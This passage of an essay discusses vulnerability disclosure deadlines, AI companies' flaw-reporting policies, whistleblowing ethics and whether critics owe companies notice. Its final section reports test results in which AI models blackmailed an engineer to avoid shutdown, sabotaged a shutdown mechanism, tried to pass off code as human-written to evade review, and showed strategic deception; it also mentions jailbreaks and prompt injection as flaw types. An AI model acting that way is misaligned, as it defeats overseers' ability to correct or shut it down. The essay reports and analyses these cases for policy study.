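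A quick patch costs the vendor more, but users lose more when a patch is slow because attackers have longer to find and exploit the fault. The vendor bears only part of the users' losses, for instance through lost sales, so without a deadline it usually patches later than would be best overall. Publishing the fault makes attacks more likely, which increases losses for both users and the vendor, so a vendor that knows the publication date has a reason to finish the patch before then.

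In a simplified example with invented figures, a vendor spends $36 million divided by *T* to produce a patch in *T* days, so finishing in 120 days costs $300,000 and finishing in 60 costs $600,000. Until the patch arrives, users lose an average of $10,000 a day while the vulnerability is secret and $100,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

If nobody ever publishes the vulnerability, a vendor that takes *T* days to fix it has a total cost of $36 million/*T* + $2,500*T*, which is lowest at 120 days. With all of the users' losses included, the total is $36 million/*T* + $10,000*T*, which is lowest at 60 days. A vendor that minimizes only its own cost therefore makes users wait twice as long as they should.

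A 60-day deadline removes the delay. Taking one more day would save the vendor about $10,000 on the patch but add $25,000 to its share of the losses, so it finishes on day 60.

| Policy | Patch arrives | Cost of the patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent silence | Day 120 | $0.30m | $1.20m | $1.50m |
| 90-day deadline | Day 90 | $0.40m | $0.90m | $1.30m |
| 60-day deadline | Day 60 | $0.60m | $0.60m | $1.20m |
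| 30-day deadline | Day 38 | $0.95m | $1.09m | $2.04m |
| Immediate full disclosure | Day 38 | $0.95m | $3.79m | $4.74m |

Publishing immediately gets the fastest patch but causes by far the largest losses. The 30-day deadline does worse than silence in this example because the vendor would rather patch eight days late than pay for a faster patch. These rankings depend on the figures used. If publication barely helped attackers, a short deadline would do much better.

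Arora, Telang and Xu also let the quality of the patch vary, and found that longer secrecy does not always produce a better patch. In another version of their model, some users can protect themselves before the patch arrives, for example by switching off the faulty feature. The planner then publishes sooner, because those users can act on the warning.

### Does publication speed up patches in practice?

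Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested part of this theory in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, and measured how long vendors took to release patches before and after the details became public. They accounted for differences such as the vulnerability's severity and whether the software was open source.

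At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the vulnerability was public. For example, if a secret vulnerability has a 1% chance of being patched each day, it has about a 26% chance of being patched within 30 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the 30-day chance rises to about 53%.

Vendors also responded faster to severe vulnerabilities, and open-source vendors were faster than others. Vendors responded more slowly to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had not disclosed, so their speed may depend on who publishes a vulnerability as well as on whether anyone does.

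The study may overstate the effect of publication because the choice of which vulnerabilities to publish wasn't random. People may have published some because attackers were already using them, and vendors would have hurried to fix those anyway. The estimate could also be too low, because CERT/CC normally published after 45 days, so many of the "secret" reports already came with a deadline. The study therefore partly compares publication with the threat of publication, and the difference between publication and permanent secrecy could be larger.

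### Why deadlines are getting shorter

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero announced that it would publish the details of each vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had released a fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Previously, a vendor that met the deadline had another 30 days to get its patch to users before Project Zero published the details. The deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

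Project Zero says large language models help attackers find faults and work out from a patch which fault it fixes. It says they also make it more likely that several people will find the same fault while it is still secret. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

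Anthropic announced similar cuts three days later. Vendors will have 30 days to fix serious vulnerabilities that it reports from 1 January 2027 and 45 days to fix others, instead of 90 days. The company argued that AI can also help write fixes, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

Both arguments make sense in the patching example. If attackers' own discoveries raise users' losses from $10,000 to $40,000 a day while a flaw is secret, the best deadline falls from 60 days to about 38. If AI also halves the cost of a patch, the best deadline falls to about 27 days.

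But vendors may not be able to produce patches that quickly. They told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed faults, and that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the faults it had found before more serious ones. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that software maintainers would "burn out and give up". Project Zero delayed the 30-day deadline until 2028 partly because of such concerns.

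OpenAI took a more lenient approach in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). It sets no deadline by default for faults it finds in other organisations' software, though it may publish them when it thinks the public interest requires it. It argued that its models would find more complex faults that might take longer to repair.

These rules cover faults that AI companies find in other people's software. Anthropic's new deadlines do not generally apply to faults outsiders report to Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The company will publish a serious vulnerability in another vendor's software after 30 days, but participants in its own weapons-related bounty need its consent to publish even resolved findings. The danger of weapons information may justify some of that difference, but it does not justify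 keeping the time taken to fix a fault secret.

### What AI companies let people report

Piao, Woods and Li (2025) conducted the fullest survey of AI companies' own rules, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took 264 AI vendors from lists by the research firm Gartner, then searched the companies' websites, bounty platforms and search engines for any policy on reporting vulnerabilities. Two researchers independently coded a sample of the passages about AI and agreed closely.

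About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, and another 16% accepted reports without paying for them. Some gave only a contact address, and 96 vendors (36%) had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups by how they treated AI flaws:

- 46 actively clarified how to report them. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, gave detailed guidance and encouraged reports. Another 29 simply added AI to their existing rules, and eight, including OpenAI, directed AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing.
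- 115 accepted vulnerability reports but did not mention AI flaws in their policies.
- 103 were restrictive, either because they had no channel at all or, in seven cases, because they refused reports about AI.

Developers of AI models did better than the average vendor. Only 8% had no reporting channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws explicitly. But their policies favoured some kinds of flaw over others. The table shows how often the vendors' policies accepted or excluded selected types.

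| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Theft of the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (text that overrides a model's instructions) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accepted reports of flaws that threatened customers' data or the company's own property, but often excluded reports of harmful behaviour by the model. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The real mismatch is somewhat smaller, because journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot's offensive answer than a security flaw that a company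 quietly fixes.

Some exclusions have sensible reasons. A bounty team can't easily pay for every fact a model makes up, and five vendors excluded flaws that nobody could reproduce reliably. OpenAI wrote in its policy that safety problems with models "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google wrote in its own policy that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible.

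Google's other argument for excluding jailbreaks, that each one affects only the user's own session, is weaker. That test works for judging whether an attacker can steal another customer's data, but it misses the harm when a model helps someone build a weapon, because the victims are not customers in another session.

Of the 33 bounty programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other vulnerabilities, nine generally paid more and four paid less. These payments don't suggest that companies regard AI flaws as trivial.

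The policies date from August 2025 or earlier and are only a rough guide to what companies do. The company behind the coding tool Cursor had no policy on AI flaws but had still fixed some. Policies that mentioned AI were about twice as likely as others to include a response time (65% compared with 31%), but Piao and colleagues did not measure whether companies kept to those times or fixed what people reported.

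### When a flaw affects several developers

Someone who finds a vulnerability may also have to choose between many reporting systems. Longpre and colleagues, who developed FLARE-AI, compared 12 systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three allowed people to report anonymously, which matters to an employee who fears retaliation. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations.

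Those provisions may have little effect in practice. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors, even when competitors' models might have the same flaw. Finders therefore had to notify each developer themselves, through forms with different questions. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, and one from the security organisation MITRE had 53.

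FLARE-AI addresses this by letting people write one report and send it to as many developers, security bodies and databases as they choose. It has six required questions and asks others only when they are relevant. The team refined the design with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also drew on an earlier paper, published in 2025, in which Longpre and others described AI flaw reporting as neither streamlined nor interoperable. Following that paper, FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, including those that involve no attacker.

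The people who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the finder has gone public or soon will, because it helps them decide what to handle first. This suggests that the prospect of publication gets a report handled sooner, as the patching model predicts. Only two of the 12 systems, CERT/CC's and Google's, included a question about publication.

FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send, but it can't make a company respond. Its designers have tested prototypes with security researchers who filed reports on real flaws. The designers leave its effect on the number of reports and on triage to future research.

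Sharing a report widely also has risks. Project Zero normally declines to give its reports to third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. FLARE-AI lets the finder choose who receives a report and does not store reports centrally, which reduces these risks but does not remove them. A report about a flaw in one company's product probably needs only one recipient. If a flaw affects many companies, notifying only one could leave the others exposed once that company fixes it and the finder publishes.

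Chip makers faced this problem with Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in processors from several manufacturers. Project Zero extended its disclosure deadline to 216 days, one of ten extensions it had given in about 2,100 cases. An AI flaw shared by many developers may need similar treatment, but somebody has to set one date for all of them. CERT/CC does this for software, but Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers knew about it.

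### Protection for people who test AI systems

Researchers may keep quiet because they fear a lawsuit or a ban. Companies' terms of use often forbid the behaviour that testers need to try, and a ban can end a research project even if nobody sues. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that developers voluntarily promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows established disclosure practices, and not to close researchers' accounts for it.

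The proposal's most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's rules at the time allowed the company to decide this alone. A company with that power could withdraw protection from a researcher just because the findings were embarrassing.

A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of the major developers offered comprehensive protection. Piao and colleagues found some kind of safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of those that didn't. But the policies that mentioned AI flaws often excluded jailbreaks and harmful output, so a clause that covers only permitted tests may not help people who study those problems.

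HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). It builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, as CyberScoop reported. The department's policy covers only criminal charges, so researchers still need a company's own promise not to sue or ban them.

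Developers can act without legislation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that they publish explicit permission to test, channels for reporting many kinds of harm, and a promise not to retaliate. In return, researchers would have to follow responsible disclosure practices, avoid misusing sensitive information, and show in any dispute that they had done both.

The protection the safe harbour offers then depends on how "responsible" is defined. If it means telling the company and waiting a fixed time, researchers who do so can publish safely. If it means waiting for the company's consent, researchers are safe only if they accept that they may never be able to publish.

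### Which safety failures fit these rules?

The rules for reporting vulnerabilities best fit security flaws in AI products. For example, CAISI privately reported two flaws in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI, which fixed them before describing them in public.

Keeping quiet about a missing model card for 90 days protects nobody, because attackers gain nothing from learning that a company has failed to publish a document. In the patching example, publication raises users' losses from $10,000 to $100,000 a day. Publicly pointing out a missing card embarrasses the company but doesn't raise users' losses, so there is no case for waiting. The same is true of a safety framework that a company has quietly weakened or a broken promise to test a model.

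Hidden incidents usually resemble missing documents, unless the weakness behind the incident hasn't been fixed. In that case, a critic can reveal the event and withhold the technical details. Long secrecy can also hurt victims. If an AI agent has broken into a website, the owner can't repair the damage without knowing about it. OpenAI's targets of six or 12 business days for simpler incidents are a better model here than 90 days.

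Harmful behaviour towards ordinary users is different because the harm doesn't require a skilled attacker. If a toy explains where to find knives, a parent who hears about it can take the toy away. Arora, Telang and Xu's planner shortens the period of secrecy in such cases, because users can protect themselves without waiting for the vendor.

Jailbreaks that produce dangerous information are the hardest case, because secrecy matters a great deal but there may be no complete fix to wait for. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines of a program, whereas a model's behaviour comes from patterns it learned from data. Retraining the model or adding a filter may only make the failure rarer.

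Suppose a technique works in 40 of 100 attempts before an update and in two of 100 afterwards. This substantial reduction counts as remediation, but a determined user could still succeed by repeating the technique. The finder and the developer would need to agree on an acceptable rate before anyone could say whether the developer had met a deadline. Project Zero found that even with ordinary software, agreeing with vendors on whether a fault was fixed was becoming unmanageable, and it now publishes on a fixed date regardless.

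Copying that rule for dangerous jailbreaks would be a mistake. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed vulnerability rarely helps attackers much, because it usually reveals only one part of what they need and the rest takes considerable skill. A jailbreak, however, may work without further effort. The early notice that Project Zero introduced in 2025 would suit jailbreaks much better. A finder could publish the developer's name, the product and the date of the report. At the deadline, the finder could publish how the developer had responded, while still withholding the technique.

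A company may also deny that the behaviour is a flaw. Project Zero says such disagreements are rare in security. They are likely to be more common in AI safety, because the same output can offend one group and not another, and because society's expectations change after a model's release (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024, *Building Trust*). *Building Trust* recommends separate but parallel processes for security vulnerabilities and safety hazards, with ethicists, policymakers and the public involved in the process for safety hazards.

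If a vendor tells Project Zero that it won't fix a reported fault, the team immediately publishes the details, marked "WontFix", with its own assessment of the vendor's response. Publication does no harm if the fault isn't a security problem, but the rule gives a vendor that is wrong about this a reason to look again before replying. Project Zero says that vendors now assess its reports much more carefully.

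The rule would work well for a biased classifier or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because a company that calls such behaviour normal has no grounds for asking critics to keep it secret. For a dangerous jailbreak, a critic could safely publish only the company's refusal, because its denial does not make the technique less useful to an attacker.

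## When is public criticism justified, and is the company owed notice?

Disclosure rules specify how long critics should wait before publishing, but not whether publishing is justified. Philosophers have mostly approached that question through whistleblowing, because an employee who goes public breaks an employer's trust. In *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, Boot (2022) notes that people often treat whistleblowing as a wrong that needs a justification. Boot also asks whether it can ever be a duty, given that employers demote, bully and fire the people who do it.

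### De George's five conditions

The standard answer comes from the American business ethicist Richard De George. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the rule of thumb that De George offered to engineers and other workers in large corporations. They may go public about a product's safety if they meet the first three of these conditions, and they must do so if they meet all five:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
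2. They have told their superiors.
3. Their immediate superiors did nothing satisfactory, and they have exhausted the other channels inside the company, including the board.
4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

The fifth condition is very hard for employees of AI companies to meet. Nobody has yet shown with a proper comparison that publicity gets AI safety failures fixed, so employees will rarely have strong evidence that it will work in their case. On De George's view, many AI employees are therefore permitted to go public, but few are obligated to.

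The third condition is also demanding. Shane Jones wrote to Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer only on the day CNBC ran his story. Under a strict reading of the condition, he went public too soon, because the board had no time to act. That seems too harsh on someone who had already raised the problem repeatedly and been refused.

The conditions are surprisingly lenient about evidence. De George requires convincing evidence before an employee has a duty to go public, but not before going public is permissible, so his rule seems to allow a sincere employee to accuse a company on thin evidence. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* criticizes the guidelines for a different reason, that they take for granted the moral courage needed to follow them.

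### Davis's account of complicity

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Davis (1996) argued that the standard theory does not fit what we know about actual whistleblowers in three ways, known as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. First, we don't normally require people to wreck their careers to protect strangers, yet De George's rule can require that. Second, many whistleblowers reveal wrongs that were not about to injure anyone. Third, whistleblowers often fail to prevent the harm, so some of the people we most admire for speaking out had no duty to do so under the standard theory.

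Davis's test case is Roger Boisjoly, who testified to the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster. His testimony came too late to save the shuttle's crew. If he was right to testify, as most people think, the reason must be something other than preventing their deaths.

Davis justifies disclosure on the grounds of complicity. Jing (2024), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, explains that on this view members of an organisation ought to disclose its wrongdoing if doing so lets them avoid taking part in it, because taking part is wrong in itself, whatever the disclosure achieves. Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis misread both the theory and some of the cases, including Challenger.

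The two accounts differ on broken promises. Suppose an engineer helps to release a model after the company has skipped a safety test it publicly promised. The release may never hurt anyone, so De George's first condition is hard to meet. Davis would be more concerned that the engineer's own work is helping the company to deceive people. Davis's account therefore fits missing tests and hidden incidents better, because the wrongdoing in those cases is clear even when the harm is uncertain.

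But the argument from complicity doesn't apply to outsiders. Barton-Cooper had no part in building xAI's models, so could not be complicit in their flaws. The argument also leaves open whether an employee could resign silently. Resigning would end the employee's involvement, except that their past work would remain in the product, and so would the danger.

Jing also describes a less heroic view of reporting wrongdoing, from the philosophers Ceva and Bocchiola, who see it as part of how a well-run organisation corrects itself. Jing objects that this works only in organisations that are already transparent. In other organisations, an individual still has to decide whether to raise the problem externally.

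### Criticism as public shaming

An outsider who publicly names a company is trying to damage its reputation, which needs justification even though the outsider isn't breaking an employer's trust. The philosophers Paul Billingham and Tom Parr examined the ethics of public shaming in 2020. Three of the questions raised in the literature on shaming apply directly to AI companies: whether the accusation is accurate, whether the penalty is proportionate to the wrong, and whether the norm the target broke is legitimate.

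A requirement of accuracy fills the gap in De George's rule, because a false accusation wrongs its target even if the critic is sincere. Proportion is harder to control, because a critic chooses the words of a post but not how many people repeat them, and readers may turn on a named engineer who had no say in the decision. Writing "the company has not published the model card it promised" is safer in this respect than writing that the company is reckless, and it gives the company something specific to fix.

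Public criticism is easiest to justify when the company has already committed to the norm. Google and xAI had both signed the Seoul commitments, so their critics did not have to argue that companies should publish safety information. Condemning a company for failing to pause its research is harder to justify. Many people reject that norm, so the critic has to argue for it first.

A 2017 paper, *A justification of whistleblowing*, holds that disclosure is justified when the person has a proper intent and what they disclose is informative, truthful and of public interest. Readers can check most of these conditions, but rarely the person's intent.

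### Does a critic owe the company notice?

De George requires employees to try internal channels before going public. For an outsider, the nearest equivalent is giving the company notice before publication, and people disagree sharply about whether critics owe it. One of the fullest debates took place among followers of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and overlaps heavily with the AI safety community. In *Run Posts By Orgs*, the programmer Jeff Kaufman (2023) argued that critics should normally show an organisation their draft about a week before publishing it.

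Kaufman's main reason for giving notice is that outsiders often lack important details. An organisation that gets no warning has to choose between setting other work aside to reply, perhaps over a weekend, and replying later, when most readers have moved on. Kaufman thinks critics can tell the organisation that the post will go out as written, without negotiating, and can refuse if it keeps asking for more time. He makes exceptions for urgent matters and for critics who fear retaliation or have had a bad experience with the organisation.

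According to Lizka Vaintrob's guide for critics, *Productive criticism*, notice is most useful when a criticism depends on facts that only insiders have, such as how an organisation runs or why it made a decision. It is less useful for criticism of published research, which anyone can check. AI companies have many facts that only insiders know. For example, a critic who saw no safety results for Grok 4 might have concluded that xAI had run no tests, but Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said it had run some.

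Giving notice can also help critics catch simple mistakes. One critic published a revision of a model by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, without showing it to anyone there. A coding error had dramatically changed its conclusions. The critic concluded that checking first is worthwhile, but commenters found the error immediately, so the episode also supports settling such things in public.

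Opponents of notice worry most that some criticism will never be published if critics have to give notice first. People who feel that an organisation has mistreated them may stay silent rather than write to it. Some fear retaliation and are also afraid to admit it, so an exception for them is less useful than it sounds, because claiming it reveals the fear. Others lose momentum. Kaufman concedes this point, admitting that the post was written in one sitting and might not have been finished if it had needed to wait a week.

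How much this matters depends on how many critics give up. Suppose 100 people have drafted criticisms of AI companies, 80 sound and 20 seriously wrong, and requiring notice would stop 15 of the wrong ones. If the requirement also deters one in ten of the sound critics, the public loses eight good criticisms and avoids 15 bad ones, which is probably worth it. If it deters four in ten, the public loses 32 good ones, which probably isn't. Kaufman expects to lose "a few good posts". One opponent guessed that a notice norm would have raised by about 40% the chance that two particular critical posts never appeared or appeared a year late. Those writers would have found contacting the organisations unusually difficult, so the typical figure is presumably lower, but nobody has measured it.

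Notice also gives a hostile organisation time to prepare. Sarah Levin, replying to Kaufman, argued that organisations have to show that they respond well to criticism before critics are obliged to trust them. Levin would contact GiveWell, a charity evaluator, before publishing criticism of it, because it has celebrated its critics and paid them prizes. She would not do the same for the Centre for Effective Altruism, because she says it broke a critic's request for confidentiality and used the draft to prepare a rebuttal. A commenter on Vaintrob's guide, apparently describing the same episode, thought the leak was an honest mistake, though the result for the critic was much the same.

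The most uncompromising reply to Kaufman was that critics owe the organisation they criticise only honesty, accuracy and similar obligations, and that its interests matter only as far as they affect the public. Even on this view, critics have a reason to warn a company about an exploitable flaw, because attackers who used it would hurt the public.

### Are AI companies the kind of organisation that deserves notice?

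Kaufman's norm depends on a cooperative relationship between critic and organisation. When a commenter asked whether a customer with a bad experience must consult Amazon's press office before criticising the company publicly, Kaufman said the proposal covered only members of the effective altruism community and its organisations, and perhaps similar communities. Vaintrob likewise thinks someone who objects to McDonald's serving meat doesn't need to contact the company first.

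A large AI developer resembles Amazon more than a small charity. It has press officers and lawyers and can answer a damaging story within hours, as OpenAI did after the German wiki investigation, so the argument about ruined weekends has little force. The argument about missing facts is just as strong, though, and some safety researchers have a cooperative relationship with the labs they criticise. A researcher who meets a company's safety team every month has more reason to give notice than a stranger does, if only because it will make their next conversation easier.

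Several people in these discussions thought the bargain was one-sided, since the critic does the extra work and the organisation gets the benefit. They wanted organisations to answer questions early, before a critic has spent 30 hours on a polished article. An AI company could do this by naming someone to answer safety questions and stating publicly how long replies take. A critic who got no answer within that time would then be justified in publishing.

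A dispute in April 2025 shows how notice can fail even when both sides want it. Vetted Causes, a small group that reviews charities, had published an article about the animal charity Sinergia without warning. It explained in *Clarifying Our Intentions* that it had done so because Sinergia had made the claims publicly, anyone could verify the evidence, and letting organisations see critiques in advance could introduce bias. Forum members urged it to give notice next time, so it promised to show Sinergia its next article at least 24 hours before publication.

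According to *Request for Guidance* (VettedCauses, 2025), Sinergia's director emailed Vetted Causes on 27 March that the charity would say how long it needed once it had seen the draft. On 4 April, Vetted Causes told Sinergia that it would publish on the 10th, and it sent the draft on the 9th. Sinergia protested that Vetted Causes had ignored its request about deadlines. Vetted Causes had not understood the email as an objection to 24 hours' notice, but it postponed the article. Kaufman read the emails and judged that 24 hours was far too short and that about a week would have been reasonable. He also thought the draft was much harder to check without most of its citations.

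The two sides meant different things by "notice". A critic can tell the company the publication date, show it the draft, give it a chance to correct errors, or give it a say in the timing, and each of these gives the company more power than the one before. A critic who gives the company a fixed date and the draft, in writing, provides most of what fairness requires. *Poll advance notice of critical posts*, which polled forum members, sets a similar standard. It defines meaningful notice as enough time for the organisation to have a reasonable chance to reply when the criticism appears, even if the organisation would like longer.

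### Should people inside AI labs speak publicly?

Some members of the AI safety community argue that criticism of the leading labs is a public good that too few people supply. Everyone benefits if a lab keeps its promises, but any harm from pointing out a broken promise falls on the critic alone. Many people who work on AI safety hope for a job at a lab, and a few funders with similar views provide much of the field's money. As a result, the strongest critics tend to be people who have already given up on working at a lab.

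Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch partly disagreed. He thought the work should be called evaluation, since criticism is not good by default and needs to be accurate. He also reported that senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about his site, but acknowledged that those who disliked it were less likely to tell him.

Connor Leahy and a co-author identified only as Gabe went further in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They had met many people who privately thought that progress towards human-level AI should stop, but who publicly supported milder policies to keep their influence. Leahy and Gabe called this lying for personal gain, and argued that it isolates anyone who calls for a stop, because companies can then describe that position as extreme.

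Commenters objected to the word "lying". One argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they don't hide their preference when asked. Another warned that the accusation could make people suspect dishonesty where there is only ordinary disagreement, since many people at the labs may not believe that progress should stop.

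Researchers inside the labs have defended staying quiet on more practical grounds. In a 2025 discussion, one at Google DeepMind argued that a public call for a halt would either go unnoticed or irritate colleagues and make the researcher lose influence over safety decisions. Company press offices often demand the right to edit podcasts, and a researcher who embarrasses the company may lose permission to speak to the media. This researcher thought an internal memo would do more good than a public statement, and would have been shocked to see more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees sign such a call.

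An opponent replied that even a dozen respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. The opponent added that elected officials notice when scientists who call the risk grave don't also ask to be stopped, and may conclude that the danger isn't real. The opponent also argued that companies use their safety research to justify continuing dangerous work, so a safety researcher who isn't free to speak candidly helps make that work look responsible. This is close to Davis's idea of complicity, applied to people whose own work is benign.

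One Anthropic employee in the same discussion, however, called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and reported saying so regularly inside the company without much social penalty, but doubted this would be true at other labs.

Much of this argument concerns opinions about the whole industry, but the case for silence is much weaker when an employee knows about a specific safety failure. Prominent scientists outside the labs can call for a pause even if a researcher inside doesn't, but that researcher may be the only person able to reveal that the company skipped a promised test. The argument also needs some evidence that influence gets results. OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring, and the tests went ahead anyway. A researcher who stays quiet to keep influence could reasonably set a date by which it should have changed something.

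### Critics with something to gain

Barak and Marks worked for xAI's competitors, but their complaint about xAI's missing model card met De George's fourth condition, because the evidence would have convinced an impartial observer. Claims that rest on a critic's judgement deserve more caution. If a competitor's employee says that a company's safety culture is poor, readers can't tell how much the claim reflects the employee's knowledge and how much it reflects the employer's interests.

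A conflict of interest can also affect which failures a critic mentions. A lab employee may make ten accurate criticisms of competitors and none of their own employer, which gives readers a distorted picture. Readers can partly correct for this by reading critics who work elsewhere, or by checking whether the critic holds their own company to the same standard.

When researchers hope for a job or continued access, or outside testers depend on a company's cooperation, the influence is harder to detect because it usually leads to silence or mild wording. Campaigners have commitments of their own. For example, a finding that a company had handled a risk well would not help PauseAI's cause.

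Critics should therefore disclose their employer, recent job applications, funding and any access they depend on. Anonymous critics cannot do this fully, although some have good reasons to hide their names, like the four current OpenAI employees who signed the "right to warn" letter anonymously. Levin suggests that people stop trusting accusations from anonymous accounts that nobody can verify. Anonymous critics can still persuade people by supplying documents or a test that others can repeat.

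If justified disclosure requires a proper intent, a critic who mainly wants to hurt a rival acts wrongly even when the criticism is entirely true. A bad motive is a reason to think less of the critic and to check the evidence more carefully, but the company still has to fix the problem if it turns out to be real.

### Three cases

How much notice a critic owes the company depends on the reasons for giving it, which differ from case to case. The table compares a flaw that attackers could exploit, a broken promise that anyone can see, and an imminent danger that the company denies.

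| Question | Exploitable flaw | Visible broken promise | Imminent danger, denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would secrecy protect anyone? | Yes, until the company fixes the flaw | No | No, it would keep people from protecting themselves |
| Might the company know something the critic doesn't? | Yes, such as whether the attack still works | Occasionally, such as a document published elsewhere | Yes, but it has already had a chance to explain |
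| Who pays for the delay? | Anyone whom an attacker reaches first | People relying on the missing information | The people in danger |
| Reasonable notice | Weeks or months, with a fixed date | None, or a quick question | Hours at most |

When a flaw is exploitable, the critic's duty to notify the company is owed mainly to users. The company benefits too, but even one that has behaved badly should get notice, because releasing the details early would harm its customers. A fixed deadline keeps the company from abusing the notice period. Even if the company never replies, publishing a working attack would usually fail De George's fifth condition, because it is more likely to cause the harm than to prevent it.

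A missing model card is different because the company already knows that it hasn't published one. The notice poll excluded responses to an organisation's own recent statements, treating them as part of a conversation that the organisation had started. A commenter on Kaufman's post reasoned that a company that could easily foresee the criticism has had time to prepare an answer. People also lose interest quickly, so a critic who waits a week may lose most of the audience. Asking the company whether the document exists is still sensible, and takes one email. A critic who also claims that the company ran no tests needs to ask first, because only the company knows whether it did.

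The hardest decisions arise when a company denies an imminent danger. Suppose an engineer finds that an update has made a chatbot encourage suicidal users to harm themselves, and managers dismiss the logs as a fluke. Under De George's third condition, the engineer would have to go to the board, which might not meet for weeks. According to EBSCO's reference article on whistleblowing, experts generally favour internal channels but make exceptions for immediate danger and for cases where the employer could use the time to remove or hide damaging evidence. Both exceptions may apply here, since users are at risk and the company controls the logs.

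The managers have also already had the chance to correct the engineer or fix the chatbot, which is the main benefit of notice. The engineer could still be wrong, and a false alarm could drive people away from a service that helps them. The evidence therefore matters more in this case than in the other two, and the engineer should ask a qualified colleague to check it if that takes hours rather than days. Telling a regulator at the same time would help, because a regulator can demand the logs before anyone deletes them.

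If the evidence holds up, this case comes closest to meeting all five of De George's conditions. Users and their families can stop using the chatbot as soon as they hear about it, so there is good reason to expect that publicity will prevent harm even if the company never admits the fault. The engineer would then have a duty to speak, and might lose their job for doing so. Even in California, SB 53 would not protect an engineer who went to the press.

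## Can public criticism make safety worse?

Public criticism can do harm even when the critic is right. It may punish the companies that disclose the most, push a company to weaken a safeguard, or provoke it to retaliate against its critics. The evidence for these effects is uneven. OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics are documented, but no developer is known to have published less because of a public backlash.

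### The reaction to Anthropic's blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page system card. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the test that attracted the most attention. Testers gave the model access to a made-up company's emails, which showed that a newer AI system was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When the testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer shut it down.

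News outlets ran headlines saying the model "will scheme". In another test, the model had reported apparently unethical conduct to the authorities, and people on social media attacked Anthropic over this "ratting". Some said the results made users distrust the company as well as the model. But Anthropic had designed the blackmail test to force a choice between manipulation and shutdown, and because of its testing, it released the model under stricter safety protocols than any earlier one. Much of the anger was therefore directed at Anthropic for finding a problem and publishing it.

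Goldman feared that other developers would respond by disclosing less, but the article's examples don't show this. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's refusal to publish one for GPT-4.1 both came before the blackmail story. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July, after the story, but there is no evidence that Anthropic's bad headlines influenced that decision.

Some later documents suggest the opposite. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro tended towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes an occasion when the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. It also reports that the model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide. Both companies published the kinds of results that caused trouble in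 2025, although the length of Anthropic's document isn't itself evidence of frankness.

This is only weak evidence that the backlash did no damage. If a company quietly dropped an embarrassing test, outsiders would probably find out only through an internal email or a former employee's account.

Saying less doesn't reliably protect a company from bad press either. Within days of Anthropic's release, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged its shutdown mechanism, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. OpenAI received much the same kind of coverage as Anthropic, although an outside group had disclosed the behavior.

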